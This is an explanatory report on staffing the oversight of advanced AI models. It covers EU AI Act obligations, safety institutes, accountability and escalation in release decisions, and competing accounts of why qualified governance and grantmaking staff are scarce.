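# Staffing AI governance: who is accountable, who judges uncertain evidence and who can escalate

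## The people who govern advanced AI and what their work requires

AI governance is the work of setting rules for artificial intelligence and making sure developers and users follow them. For the most capable AI models, it relies on laws, AI companies' own policies, and *evaluations*, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. These have an effect only when people interpret them and act. Officials have to be able to tell whether a company has complied with the law, and managers have to be willing to hold back a product when company policy calls for it. Someone also has to work out what the test results mean, which can be hard because the tests are new and a result may support more than one reading.

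Many organisations that employ these people report a shortage of them, but they disagree about why. Headcount is only one part of *governance capacity*, which is an organisation's ability to carry out its oversight duties, given its staff, skills, money, access to information and legal powers. An office has little capacity if it employs forty experts but has no right to examine a model, or if it has every legal right but nobody who can interpret the results.

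### Two labour markets with one name

Employers use the phrase "AI governance" for two different lines of work. The larger job market is in corporate compliance, where staff oversee how a bank, a retailer or a telephone company uses AI. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) describes this market using a survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries. In the survey, 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, and about half of the staff who did the work were in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. At Mastercard, one of the report's case studies, a core team screens the company's AI projects and sends any that may be high-risk to a council of senior leaders.

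Most organisations in the IAPP and Credo AI survey, which dates from spring 2024, reported a need for more AI governance staff but seem to have planned to use privacy or compliance staff they already had. Respondents expected to need an average of 9.8 people on AI governance over the following year, and only 10 organisations out of 671 expected to need no more staff, but only 8% were recruiting an AI governance professional at the time. Both publishers have an interest in the results, because the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers a certificate in AI governance and Credo AI is a vendor in the field. The document is also inconsistent about the share of respondents who complained of a shortage of qualified professionals, giving 23.5% in one place and 31% in another. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) cites a later McKinsey survey in which AI-specific governance roles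 grew by 17% in 2025, as companies moved the work from their data teams into dedicated posts.

The other market is much smaller. It consists of the people who oversee the most capable models, which might help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, or might escape their developer's control. Few companies make such models. The experts who drafted the European Union's safety rules for them assumed, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. The people in this market are evaluators, risk managers, officials and policy analysts, along with *generalists*, the term in AI safety hiring for those who run operations, programmes or organisations rather than do research.

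Jobs in AI governance can require quite different skills. A compliance officer at a bank may ask whether a lending tool breaks discrimination law, while an evaluator at an AI company asks whether an unreleased model can do something dangerous that no earlier model could. A survey of employers like the bank is therefore weak evidence about the supply of such evaluators. The main subject here is the people who oversee the most capable models.

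### The rules they work with

The main legal example is the EU's AI Act. It defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that can perform many different tasks, and it places extra duties on providers of the most capable models because of what it calls "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content; providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report incidents and protect the model against intruders. Officials presume systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps), a threshold now under review. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since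 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The Act gives little detail on how to assess a systemic risk. Independent experts supplied that detail in a voluntary document, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose Safety and Security chapter sets out step-by-step procedures. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

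Each signatory to the Code must adopt a *safety framework*, a company policy that sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides. Several companies had published frameworks voluntarily before the Code existed. Under the Code, the AI Office receives the full text, but the public may see only a summary. CSET criticised the chapter for how little outsiders can learn from it.

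### Four kinds of employer

Regulators can compel AI providers to act. The *AI Office* is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *European AI Office*, the Office can evaluate models, request information and corrective measures from providers, and apply sanctions. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It has begun with the milder powers. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and by late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU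 AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Under the Code, though, the provider sets the level of acceptable risk. CSET is somewhat reassured that companies must set that level in advance, so that they cannot loosen it when a launch is near. This protection is only partial, because a signatory may revise its framework if it records what changed and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it.

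Government testing institutes have expertise but no power to compel developers. The UK AI Security Institute (*UK AISI*) tests advanced models but does not regulate them. The US Commerce Department runs a counterpart, *CAISSI*, which was called CAISI until 2026 and the US AI Safety Institute before that. UK AISI has stressed that it never certifies or endorses a model as safe. It aims to help governments decide whether to intervene. The trade association techUK (2024) pointed out that developers still decide whether to release their models.

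AI safety institutes have depended on developers' goodwill even to test their models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* cited press reports from UK AISI's early days that three of the four major developers had not given it the pre-release access it requested. In return for access, an institute can offer companies national-security information they do not have, according to the think tank CEPA.

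AI companies hold the models and the test data. They employ the evaluators who see a new model first and the executives who decide whether to sell it, and they can stop a release without anyone's permission. Companies that sign the European Commission's Code promise to go ahead only if they have judged the risks acceptable, which leaves that judgment to their own employees.

Independent evaluators and policy organisations have the least formal power. An outside test gives what UK AISI calls a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. For models already on the market, signatories to the Code must in most cases give enough outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and may not normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators' strongest tool is therefore publishing their findings. Policy organisations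 such as CSET and the Ada Lovelace Institute mostly work from documents rather than models. They analyse the rules and press governments to use them. In November 2026, for example, civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement, according to Uuk.

### Who answers, who warns and who can stop

An *accountable role* is a post whose holder must answer for a stated decision or outcome. *Responsibility* is broader, because anyone with a task is responsible for doing it. A dozen engineers and advisers may share responsibility for a test, while one executive is accountable for the release that depends on it. The Code uses "responsibility" for both, so readers have to check which meaning applies each time.

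*Judgement under uncertainty* is choosing whether and how to act when the evidence cannot settle how large a risk is. *Escalation* is passing a concern to a person or body with more power to act on it, and *authority to escalate* is a recognised right to do so, upward or outward, without permission from the people whose work is in question. *Stop authority* is the power to halt or delay training, testing or release. Authority to escalate does not include stop authority, though the two are easily confused. A researcher may be free to write to the board but unable to delay a launch, and the chief executive who could cancel the launch may never hear of the problem.

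### One test result, followed through the chain

In a hypothetical case, a company that has signed the Code is preparing to release a model. Its framework sets a threshold for cyberattacks. The company must add safeguards before release if the model, working alone, can break into a realistic test network in at least 10% of attempts. An evaluator runs 40 attempts, and the model succeeds in 3 (7.5%).

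That is below the line, but the evaluator reads the logs and finds that in two of the three successes, a technician had left a password in an open file by mistake. In twelve of the failures, the software connecting the model to the network crashed before the model could finish. Without the two flawed successes, the rate is 1 in 38, less than 3%. Without the twelve crashed runs, it is 3 in 28, almost 11%, which is over the line. Forty attempts is also a small sample. Even if every run counts, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to about 20%. The evaluator cannot tell which side of the line the model is on, so they make the most ordinary kind of escalation and send the result, with these notes, to a manager.

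The manager has to decide how much weight to give the evidence. Repeating the test would take two weeks and might not settle the matter, since a determined attacker could draw more capability out of the model than the evaluator did. Evaluators call this problem under-elicitation. Companies following the European Commission's Code must leave a safety margin for it, for later gains in capability and for safeguards that people get around. The Code requires only an "appropriate" margin and gives no figure, so somebody has to choose one. The manager recommends treating the model as if it had crossed the line.

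The accountable executive now decides whether to release the model as planned, wait for the second test, or offer the model to vetted customers first. Suppose the executive offers it to vetted customers first, orders the second test, and signs a statement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The company must report all this to the regulator, the AI Office, in a Model Report before it puts the model on the market. The report must include the test results, the reasons for judging the risk acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The Code also has a faster reporting process for serious incidents, with a five-day deadline for a major cybersecurity breach, but it does not apply here because no incident has occurred.

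The report comes with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five runs drawn at random from these 40 would include at least one of the three successes only about a third of the time. The Code therefore also requires the company to send any run that matters to understanding the risk, though the company's own staff first decide which runs those are. An official can ask for more samples.

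The chain can break in several places. Suppose that the evaluator's post is vacant and a program simply reports the score. The 7.5% then goes up the line as a pass, nobody opens the logs, and the manager and the executive both act sensibly on a misleading number. A vacancy at the regulator does its damage later: the company files an honest report, and no official has the time or the training to see what the notes on the crashed runs imply. (The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.)

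Or suppose the company has filled every post but has never settled whether the head of security or the head of product decides on release. The manager writes to both, and each assumes the other is dealing with it. The launch date arrives without anyone having overruled the warning, and afterwards nobody can say whose decision it was.

Escalation can fail even when every post is filled and everyone knows their job, because someone lacks the power to act. If the manager can only advise and the product team controls the release date, the manager may take the concern to the board and the model may still be released on schedule. People outside the company face similar limits. If UK AISI had tested the model, it could warn ministers but could not order a delay. An independent evaluator who gets access only after release cannot publish findings before then.

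### Four diagnoses

Hiring another evaluator would fix the vacancy. It would not settle who decides, and it would give the manager no control over the launch date. So people who agree that oversight of advanced AI is weak can still disagree about the cure. There are four main diagnoses:

- Too few people have the experience to do this work.
- There are enough candidates, but training and hiring select the wrong skills.
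- Capable people exist, but public bodies cannot recruit and keep them.
- Capable people are already in post, but they lack the authority and independence to act on what they find.

More than one of these claims can be true, and the weight each deserves depends on four questions. The first is how many people oversight needs. With 5 to 15 companies to watch, the number could be modest, which would make a general shortage less plausible than a shortage in particular places. The second is whether naming an accountable person changes what an organisation decides or only makes it easier to assign blame afterwards. The third is whether anyone can define judgement under uncertainty well enough to test candidates for it. The claim that employers select the wrong skills depends on this, because they cannot select for a quality they cannot recognise. The fourth is whether warnings already reach someone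 with the power to act. If they do, the case for giving staff more authority is much weaker. If they don't, new recruits will produce more warnings that never reach anyone who can act.

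## First view: too few experienced people exist

The first view is that many capable people want to oversee advanced AI, but few have done similar work for long enough to manage without help. Governments can pay for more training places and organisations can advertise more posts without getting more experienced people. Experience takes years to build, mostly by working beside someone who already has it.

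The idea is plausible given what oversight work involves. In the hypothetical case above, the evaluator had to suspect that a passing score was misleading, and the manager had to choose a safety margin with no figure to base it on. A beginner can follow a written procedure but needs someone to ask when there isn't one.

### How a shortage of seniors keeps juniors out

The most direct evidence comes from MATS, which runs a research fellowship in AI safety. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 people for MATS. They were hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, think tanks, non-profits and government bodies. Most of the interviews were about technical research and fewer were about governance. Teichman called the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

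According to the account he drew from them, a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops, so an organisation may have the money for more juniors but nobody to supervise them. It responds by hiring people who need little supervision and can set their own research agenda and contribute from the start. Those people are usually experienced already, so juniors who might have become as good after a few years in the job don't get hired. MATS reports that this keeps promising candidates out of the field. It should also mean fewer senior people a few years later, though this is an inference.

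The same shortage affects how organisations hire. A bad hire uses up supervision time that the organisation cannot spare, so managers rely most on having worked with the candidate or on the word of a colleague whose standards they know. Interviewees gave less weight to credentials, interviews and even publications, and one remarked that every professor calls their students brilliant. Fellowships let employers watch someone work for months. Some interviewees still found a three-month project too short to show whether a researcher can do well without close supervision, which employers short of supervisors need to know.

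This account does not fit every employer. Some of the larger organisations in the study had room for more people, but their own headcount rules prevented them from hiring.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a field has 100 senior people and each can supervise two juniors, which makes 200 junior posts. A junior takes five years to become senior, so 40 finish each year and 40 posts open up. Half of those who finish stay in the field. The number of new seniors each year is then:

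seniors × juniors per senior × share who stay ÷ years to become senior = 100 × 2 × 0.5 ÷ 5 = 20

The formula does not include the number of trainees. If 1,000 people finish a training course each year and compete for 40 posts, one in 25 gets in. If funders double the courses, 2,000 people compete for the same 40 posts, one in 50 gets in, and the field still gains 20 senior people a year. The extra trainees help only if a larger pool lets employers find people who learn faster or are more likely to stay.

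Other changes do more:

| Change | Junior posts | Juniors who finish each year | New seniors each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 40 | 20 |
| Twice as many trainees | 200 | 40 | 20 |
| Three juniors per senior | 300 | 60 | 30 |
| Three juniors per senior, but only a third stay | 300 | 60 | 20 |
| Three-quarters stay instead of half | 200 | 40 | 30 |

Asking each senior to take a third junior creates 100 posts at once, but the people who fill them need five years to become senior. If more juniors leave because they get less supervision, and only a third stay, the gain disappears. Keeping more of the existing juniors works sooner, and hiring experienced people from another field works soonest. Twenty such recruits match the number of juniors who become senior in a year, and they can supervise another 40 juniors.

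The example is optimistic in two ways. It assumes that no seniors leave, but if 20 left each year, the number of seniors would not grow. It also assumes that employers fill every junior post. If they are as selective as MATS describes and fill only half, the field gains 10 seniors a year.

### How many people are in training

Many people are training for AI safety work. A literature review from April 2026, covering about three years of published material on AI safety hiring, estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships in 2026. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. A separate estimate put the AI safety field at the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in everything else, including governance. The 2026 fellows would therefore number about twice the 2025 workforce.

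MATS has reported that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. That rate can hardly hold for all 2,000 fellows, because it would mean 1,600 people finding work in a field estimated to have employed fewer than that in 2025. Either the staff estimate is too low, the fellowship total counts some people twice, or many fellows will not find a job in the field. Some double counting is likely, because people move between programmes. A tally of alumni found 29 moves between the fellowship at GovAI, a governance research organisation, and three other governance programmes.

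Far fewer people train for governance. The review's author identified roughly 15 to 20 fellowships for policy and governance roles, and guessed that they produce graduates in the mid-hundreds each year. At least a few left places unfilled, possibly because too few applicants met the standard. The author was less certain about governance than about any other part of the field, having found almost no public information on what governance organisations need. The review relies heavily on material from MATS, so it does not independently confirm what MATS found, and its author had been in the field for only four months. It also reports a similar scarcity of senior generalists and a shortage of grantmakers.

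So the shortage in technical research is very unlikely to be of willing beginners. The same is probably true of governance, but that is a guess based on little evidence.

### What governance candidates lack

In governance, MATS's interviewees complained mostly about a particular kind of experience. The main gap was knowledge of policy combined with time spent working in government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, what regulatory tools are available or how officials make policy in practice. (The examples are American, and the complaint may carry over only loosely to Brussels or London.)

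Much of this knowledge is tacit, or hard to write down. It includes knowing when a proposal has a chance, how to work with both parties and how to get a decision through a bureaucracy. MATS concluded that reading alone cannot teach it, and recommended placing trainees in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks instead of giving them independent policy projects. Interviewees also wanted people who could explain technical matters to non-experts in meetings and memos, build relationships with opponents, accept partial wins and keep going when a process was frustrating.

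An official who has never seen a company contest a regulator's request may not know which requests are worth making. A colleague who has seen it several times can teach the newcomer, but only by working alongside them, so training is again limited by how much supervision experienced staff can provide.

Employers had made related complaints in 2023, when an interviewer spoke with a small number of people hiring for AI governance at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. All of them wanted people who could develop concrete proposals for what a government or company should do. Few candidates could, because the work requires both judging whether a policy would do good overall and working out in detail who would have to do what to carry it out, skills that seldom go together. Some employers thought juniors spent too much effort learning who was who in AI governance, which is easy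 to pick up, and too little learning how institutions make decisions. The interviewer rated experience inside an institution as very helpful but not strictly necessary. By late 2025 MATS's interviewees were calling it the key gap. Both samples were small, so the change may mean little, but the complaint has persisted through more than two years of growth in training.

The 2023 interviews also contain rare evidence, from a single organisation, that a lack of supervisors can limit growth in governance as it does in technical research. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had recently hired a research manager for its AI governance team, and the lack of one had been holding back the team's growth. Nobody has shown how common this problem is among governance bodies. Regulators may not have it at all, since a large public administration has plenty of experienced managers, even if few of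 them know much about AI.

*AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (2026) draws on a third set of interviews, which comes closer to governance work: seven interviews and one written response, mostly from organisations in governance and field-building (recruiting and supporting people in AI safety). Participants reported a shortage of people with years of judgement behind them in management, policy, communications or dealing with institutions, but not of motivated juniors. Several added that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most non-research roles in weeks, but that professional judgement takes years, sometimes decades, to develop. One organisation reported that a senior recruit with no AI safety background, hired to deal with outside institutions, learned the context in weeks and had a very large effect.

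One reader with some experience of running a small AI safety organisation disputed the claim about weeks, replying that it would take far more individual mentoring than anybody provides. The interviewers acknowledged that they were trying to enter the field themselves, which gave them a reason to notice barriers and to think well of outside experience. But if the claim is even roughly right, the quickest remedy is to bring in senior people from elsewhere. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, already does some of this. Its *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists a senior fellow, Yvette Bourcicot, who has spent more than two decades in national security and technology policy, including a senior post at the US Department of the Army and work on weapons negotiations at the United Nations.

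### Automation may remove the junior jobs

MATS's interviewees mostly reported that AI tools had increased the need for experienced people rather than letting beginners fill the gap. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, with AI agents now building whole software features by themselves. Experienced engineers got more out of these agents because they could see when the code was badly designed and send it back with corrections. Juniors often accepted such code, and someone later had to rewrite it.

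The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for routine technical work and more people with strategic judgement, good instincts about what to research and the ability to direct AI systems. If they are right, automation would increase demand for senior people while removing the jobs in which juniors become senior. In the worked example, the number of junior posts would fall below 200, and the full effect on the supply of seniors would appear only years later.

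These are employers' predictions, and nobody has checked how accurate such predictions are. A reader asked whether MATS had compared its 2024 report on hiring needs with what happened next. Teichman replied that it had not, but his impression was that the report had been roughly right. The observation about code comes from software engineering, not AI governance. An evaluator who reads an AI system's summary of a log runs a similar risk of accepting a neat but wrong answer, but the interviews did not test that.

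### The finding that there is little evidence of a skills gap

An older CSET study is often relevant when employers say they cannot find AI staff. Tech Brew's *AI Hiring Is Hard, but That Doesn’t Mean There’s a Skills Gap* (2021) reported that CSET had found little evidence of a massive, urgent gap, but that wording is the journalist's. CSET's researchers wrote in their own summary that they "do not directly state the presence of shortages" and said only which groups were more likely to be scarce.

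According to *The U.S. AI Workforce* (Murdick), researchers linked the skills needed to design, develop and deploy AI to 54 official occupations, both technical and non-technical. They then drew on census records, government employment projections and job postings, with data covering the United States from 2015 to 2019. *U.S. AI Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Koslosky and colleagues, 2021) put the resulting workforce at 14 million people, or 9% of everyone employed in the country.

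CSET looked for occupations in which wages and employment were rising unusually fast, as they tend to when employers compete for too few people. It found this pattern among computer and information research scientists and judged that demand probably exceeded supply. It found signs that training was keeping up with demand for software developers and data scientists, although by October 2021 Gehlhaus and colleagues were describing the evidence on those two groups as mixed. It found no notable gap among project managers and user-experience designers.

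This is good evidence against a general shortage of people who work with AI, but it tells us very little about senior oversight staff. The data end before the AI Office or UK AISI existed, and no official occupation corresponds to "evaluator of advanced models" or "enforcer of the AI Act". Even if all of the roughly 500 people in non-technical AI safety work lived in the United States, they would be about one in 28,000 of the workforce CSET studied, too few to affect the averages even if all their posts were vacant. The summary also did not separate juniors from seniors within an occupation, so a surplus of juniors could have hidden a shortage of seniors. The one group that did look scarce was the most specialised, which if anything supports the first view.

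David Autor, an economist at MIT, raised a more serious challenge in the same Tech Brew article. He said that every hot new field sees a scramble for talent, but that most AI tools do not take years to learn. He contrasted this with surgery and nuclear engineering, where supply takes five to ten years to meet demand. In those terms, the first view holds that overseeing advanced AI is more like surgery than like learning a new tool. The interviews with governance and field-building organisations suggest that Autor is right about the AI part of the job, which takes weeks to learn, but wrong about the rest, because judgement takes longer to develop. People can acquire a good deal of that judgement in other professions.

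### A labour market without statistics

CSET has since rejected the broad definition it used in 2021. In April 2026 it explained that counting whole occupations includes many people who never work on AI and misses others who do, and that official labour statistics do not neatly capture AI work. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, then counted only jobs that require specialised AI skills and contribute directly to building AI systems. They trained a program to recognise such jobs in postings and used the results to estimate that about 519,000 people in the United States hold them. The old definition, applied to the same data, gives nearly 28 million, more than fifty times as many.

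The new count is much better at measuring who builds AI, but it leaves out most of the people who govern AI. One of the rules used to train the program marks any posting with a title like "attorney" as unrelated to AI development, so the count would exclude a lawyer hired to enforce rules on AI companies. It might include an evaluator inside an AI company, since the researchers give model benchmarking as an example of a specialised skill. It would not normally include a policy analyst or a regulator's risk assessor.

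European governments have the same difficulty. Siddhi Pal, who leads research on the AI workforce at the think tank interface, argued in Diplomatic Courier in April 2026 that governments are making decisions about a labour market without adequate data on it. National employment surveys were not designed to record where AI specialists train, where they move or why they leave, and by the time officials have redesigned a survey, the market has changed. Her team built a dataset of AI professionals across Europe because no comparable public one existed. It separates technical workers into three tiers, from people who apply AI to those who build its underlying infrastructure, because most other sources group them together. She reports that Europe trains excellent AI specialists but loses many of them.

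Pal was arguing for a larger role for research organisations like her own, but the gap she describes is real, and it is wider for oversight staff than she says. Her tiers classify technical AI workers, so they would not show how many people in Europe could run an investigation of a model provider. To test the first view, a government would need to know how long senior oversight posts stay vacant, how many qualified people apply for each and whether pay is rising faster than for similar work. Nobody appears to publish those figures. Without them, an office that fails to fill a post cannot tell whether qualified people are scarce, the salary is too low or, in public bodies, a citizenship rule excludes most candidates.

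### Experienced people who cannot get in

Without statistics, the closest evidence is testimony from people who have tried to enter the field, and it casts some doubt on the first view. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* (2026) draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals who were seriously trying to move into AI safety. They had an average of 15 years of experience, in areas including law, government, policy and technology. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs. One went through an eight-stage hiring process over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven said they could not keep trying any longer.

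Employers in the same interviews reported hundreds of applications for single posts, 670 in one case, while some posts stayed empty for months. Both facts fit the first view if nearly all the applicants are beginners. But one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates in a round who looked ready to go forward immediately.

The sample leans towards people with a grievance, because most of the 18 came forward after an earlier article on the same subject. Long experience also doesn't guarantee that someone will do the work well. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operational records did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Many of the posts were in operations or programme management, so the interviews do not show that experienced model evaluators are available outside the field.

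Employers disagree about which experience counts. A reader who had spent more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, commented on *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* that several people had told her former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI work. Yet MATS's interviewees had named government experience as the main thing their governance candidates lacked. If officials like her can do the job, there are more experienced people available than employers think, and part of the shortage comes from how they choose candidates.

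## Second view: training and hiring select the wrong skills

The second view is that enough capable people want to oversee advanced AI, but training programmes and employers select for research skill. Many vacancies need other abilities, such as running a team, dealing with officials or deciding which projects to fund. If this is right, organisations could fill many of their posts with people they now turn away.

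Most of the evidence comes from non-profit organisations and funders in AI safety. Few of them oversee AI companies directly, but they train some of the people who later do. They face a similar problem when hiring, because good judgement is hard to spot in an application.

### How researchers end up in other jobs

Chris Clay made this argument in 2025, after a selective fellowship for pre-university students and then six months of unsuccessful applications. He counted more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships but knew of only three for people who did not want to become researchers. Those three accepted at most 2% of applicants.

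Research programmes accept fewer than 5% of applicants, so the people they admit are very good at research. Those people gain a credential that employers recognise, meet others in the field and tend to stay in it. They are then the obvious candidates for jobs in management, policy or advocacy, so those jobs go to people whose best skill is research. Newcomers see that research is the established route and compete for the same fellowships, even if other work would suit them better. Clay suggested that someone at the 94th percentile in research, who would miss out on a fellowship, might be at the 99th percentile in government work.

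Clay illustrated the employers' side with two imaginary applicants for a senior management job. One did the MATS fellowship, became a researcher and rose to research manager. The other earned a business degree, managed people at a technology company and discovered AI safety mid-career. He thought many employers would see the first as more committed to the cause, although the fellowship was a normal step in a research career.

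An experienced hiring manager replied that they would also choose the researcher, but for a different reason. They could train a researcher to manage people adequately, but could not give the other applicant enough technical understanding to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed. They had once taught maths to non-technical people at an organisation in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and all of the learners had dropped out. The objection is strong for a manager who decides which research to pursue, and weaker for one who runs a budget or negotiates with a ministry. The hiring manager also conceded part of Clay's point. They had hired at least four people with less conventional backgrounds, and thought two or three of them might have been rejected by a reviewer who didn't understand what made them stand out, whereas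 reviewers already know what MATS is.

Clay spent about 30 hours on the question and rated his confidence in most of his claims as medium. His main evidence of demand was a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism. They rated leadership, policy expertise and media skills as the most valuable to recruit for, but they were answering for the whole movement, not for AI safety alone.

### Three hundred fellows and 2,500 researchers

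In April 2026 Topaz, agucova and Bates made a similar argument, with figures, in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*. They compared the 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows expected that year from about 20 programmes with around 300 from seven programmes for other kinds of work.

The research total comes from a separate analysis that combined public and private information with projections from actual figures up to late 2024. The non-research figure of 300 comes mainly from public data. The distinction between the two groups is unclear, especially in governance. Policy fellowships at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy count as research, while the Horizon and Talos fellowships, which prepare people for policy work in the United States and the EU, count as non-research. The 300 also includes university group organisers, most of whom still plan to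 become researchers.

Even accurate counts would not establish a shortage. Topaz and colleagues estimate that a few thousand people do research today and a few hundred do non-research work, roughly the same ratio as among the fellows. The programmes may therefore be training each group in proportion to existing jobs. The claim of a gap depends more on employers' reports that a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five qualify. These figures come from the team's own experience, conversations with about 30 senior leaders and accounts from unnamed organisations.

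The post also advertised a remedy by announcing the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for generalists that the organisations Kairos and Constellation run together. Kairos also runs SPAR, the largest research training programme in the field, so it has a stake in training both generalists and researchers.

*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the first cohort of 27 residents. Some worked as chiefs of staff. Others built more routes into the field, including a three-day workshop for experienced professionals and an eight-day course to introduce technical staff to policy work in Washington. The organisers hope that most residents who want a job will have a full-time one within 12 months. Whether employers hire them will be better evidence about the shortage than the fellowship counts are.

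### Hiring through personal connections

A candidate who has not been through a programme usually needs a personal connection to be hired. In the interviews for *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, four participants named personal connections as the most common way to hire for these posts, and all but one of the others implied it. Open advertisements had often produced few applications, or applicants who did not know the field. AI writing tools had made applications harder to judge, because employers can no longer infer from a polished one that its author thinks clearly. Employers short of supervisors have another reason to prefer someone a colleague can vouch for.

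*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes the process from a candidate's perspective. Marais, a freelance web designer, spent six months treating her paid work as a side project while she took career advice, studied AI safety and redesigned websites for two organisations as a volunteer. By June she had promising leads but no paid contract.

One person who replied to her, Ben West, was trying to hire generalists and could not find a good way to word the advertisement. If he put "senior" in the title, talented young people would not apply. If he invited anyone who could do a certain task, he would mostly be testing applicants' confidence. If he asked for people who had already done the task, he would leave out those who had done something slightly different. He could get good candidates by asking people whose standards he trusted for recommendations,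 but then he would hire nobody from outside his circle.

Another commenter compared this to musical chairs. A referral that moves someone from one AI safety organisation to another fills one vacancy and opens a second. This may partly explain why the organisations in the interview study felt the shortage so unevenly. The leader of a small, established research organisation did not count it among their main problems, because a referral had solved their latest operations difficulty. But a participant who matched candidates with employers across the field reported that about half the roles they handled in a year were in or close to operations.

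The study also found some support for Clay's claim that people end up working outside their best skill. One participant described operations teams whose staff had no background in operations and made decisions that others had to correct. Another described researchers who became managers out of duty. One of the interviewers, Ismaili, has a stake in the result because she is co-founding a project to close the gap.

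One Generator resident is building Talent Commons, a shared directory in which organisations would pool data on applicants who consent. Employers could use it to find candidates beyond their own contacts, though mainly people who had already applied to something in AI safety.

### Grantmakers as a test case

A grantmaker investigates proposals for a funder, recommends which to support and may recruit people to start projects that nobody has proposed. Like senior oversight work, the job requires acting on uncertain evidence when a mistake could have serious consequences. Senior staff approve the grants, but they rely on the grantmaker's knowledge of areas they have no time to study.

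Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people in the world work as AI safety grantmakers, and called this a low-confidence estimate that took 20 minutes. He had just left Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, where he had seen promising proposals rejected or delayed because nobody had time to assess them. Luke Muehlhauser, who hires grantmakers at Coefficient Giving and was advertising jobs there, made the stronger claim that a shortage of grantmakers holds back most of the new money for AI safety (lukeprog, 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). He expected a new recruit to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and wrote that hiring one fewer usually left that money unspent for another year. Even so, the organisation routinely hired fewer people than it had planned.

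The blogger Scott Alexander had already asked Hazell what stopped charities from hiring some of the many bright young people who wanted to work for them. Hazell answered that it was harder to find relatively senior people, with perhaps six or more years of experience, who could manage others and build a team. He added that funders are slow to give people influence over large sums. A busy manager may not be able to check a grantmaker's judgement quickly, whereas colleagues can review a researcher's paper before it is shared more widely. He also thought Coefficient Giving had probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

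Alexander returned to the subject in May, arguing that if the jobs required that much seniority, the advertisements should say so, because otherwise thousands of able people would apply for nothing. lukeprog replied that seniority was not a general requirement and that generalist grantmaking posts often suited people straight from university. He named four people he had hired at about that stage, each of whom had directed a great deal of money within 18 months. But he said his team could take only so many juniors before it needed more experienced managers. Hazell then explained that he had meant only that being bright was not enough, not that every grantmaker must be senior.

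Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose temporary grantmakers, sometimes including him, direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He could not see why a richer funder should find the task so hard. lukeprog answered that this fund mostly responds to applications, while his own team increasingly looks for gaps and recruits founders to fill them, which takes far more time and knowledge. That explains why his team wants skilled recruits, but it doesn't show that the approach produces better grants. Another commenter, Aaron Scher, had seen no evidence strong enough to justify confidence in the approach.

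Someone else asked why the organisation did not offer the job to the runner-up. In reply, lukeprog said that it sometimes did, but that it would not hire anyone below a high bar, partly because managers' time is scarce. In June a commenter posted what they described as the rejection email for these jobs, which mentioned more than 1,500 applications. According to the email, successful candidates showed previous involvement in AI safety or a similar field, proposed good projects and reasoned well about uncertainty in a short assignment. The last two criteria are close to the work itself, while the first also rewards people already in the field, as Clay would predict.

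Coefficient Giving hires juniors, and a shortage of managers limits how many it can take, which supports the first view. But it leaves posts empty even though it believes each one delays tens of millions of dollars. That makes sense only if a slightly weaker grantmaker would do more harm than the delay, by making bad grants or taking up managers' time, and lukeprog did not estimate that harm.

### Why hundreds apply and posts stay empty

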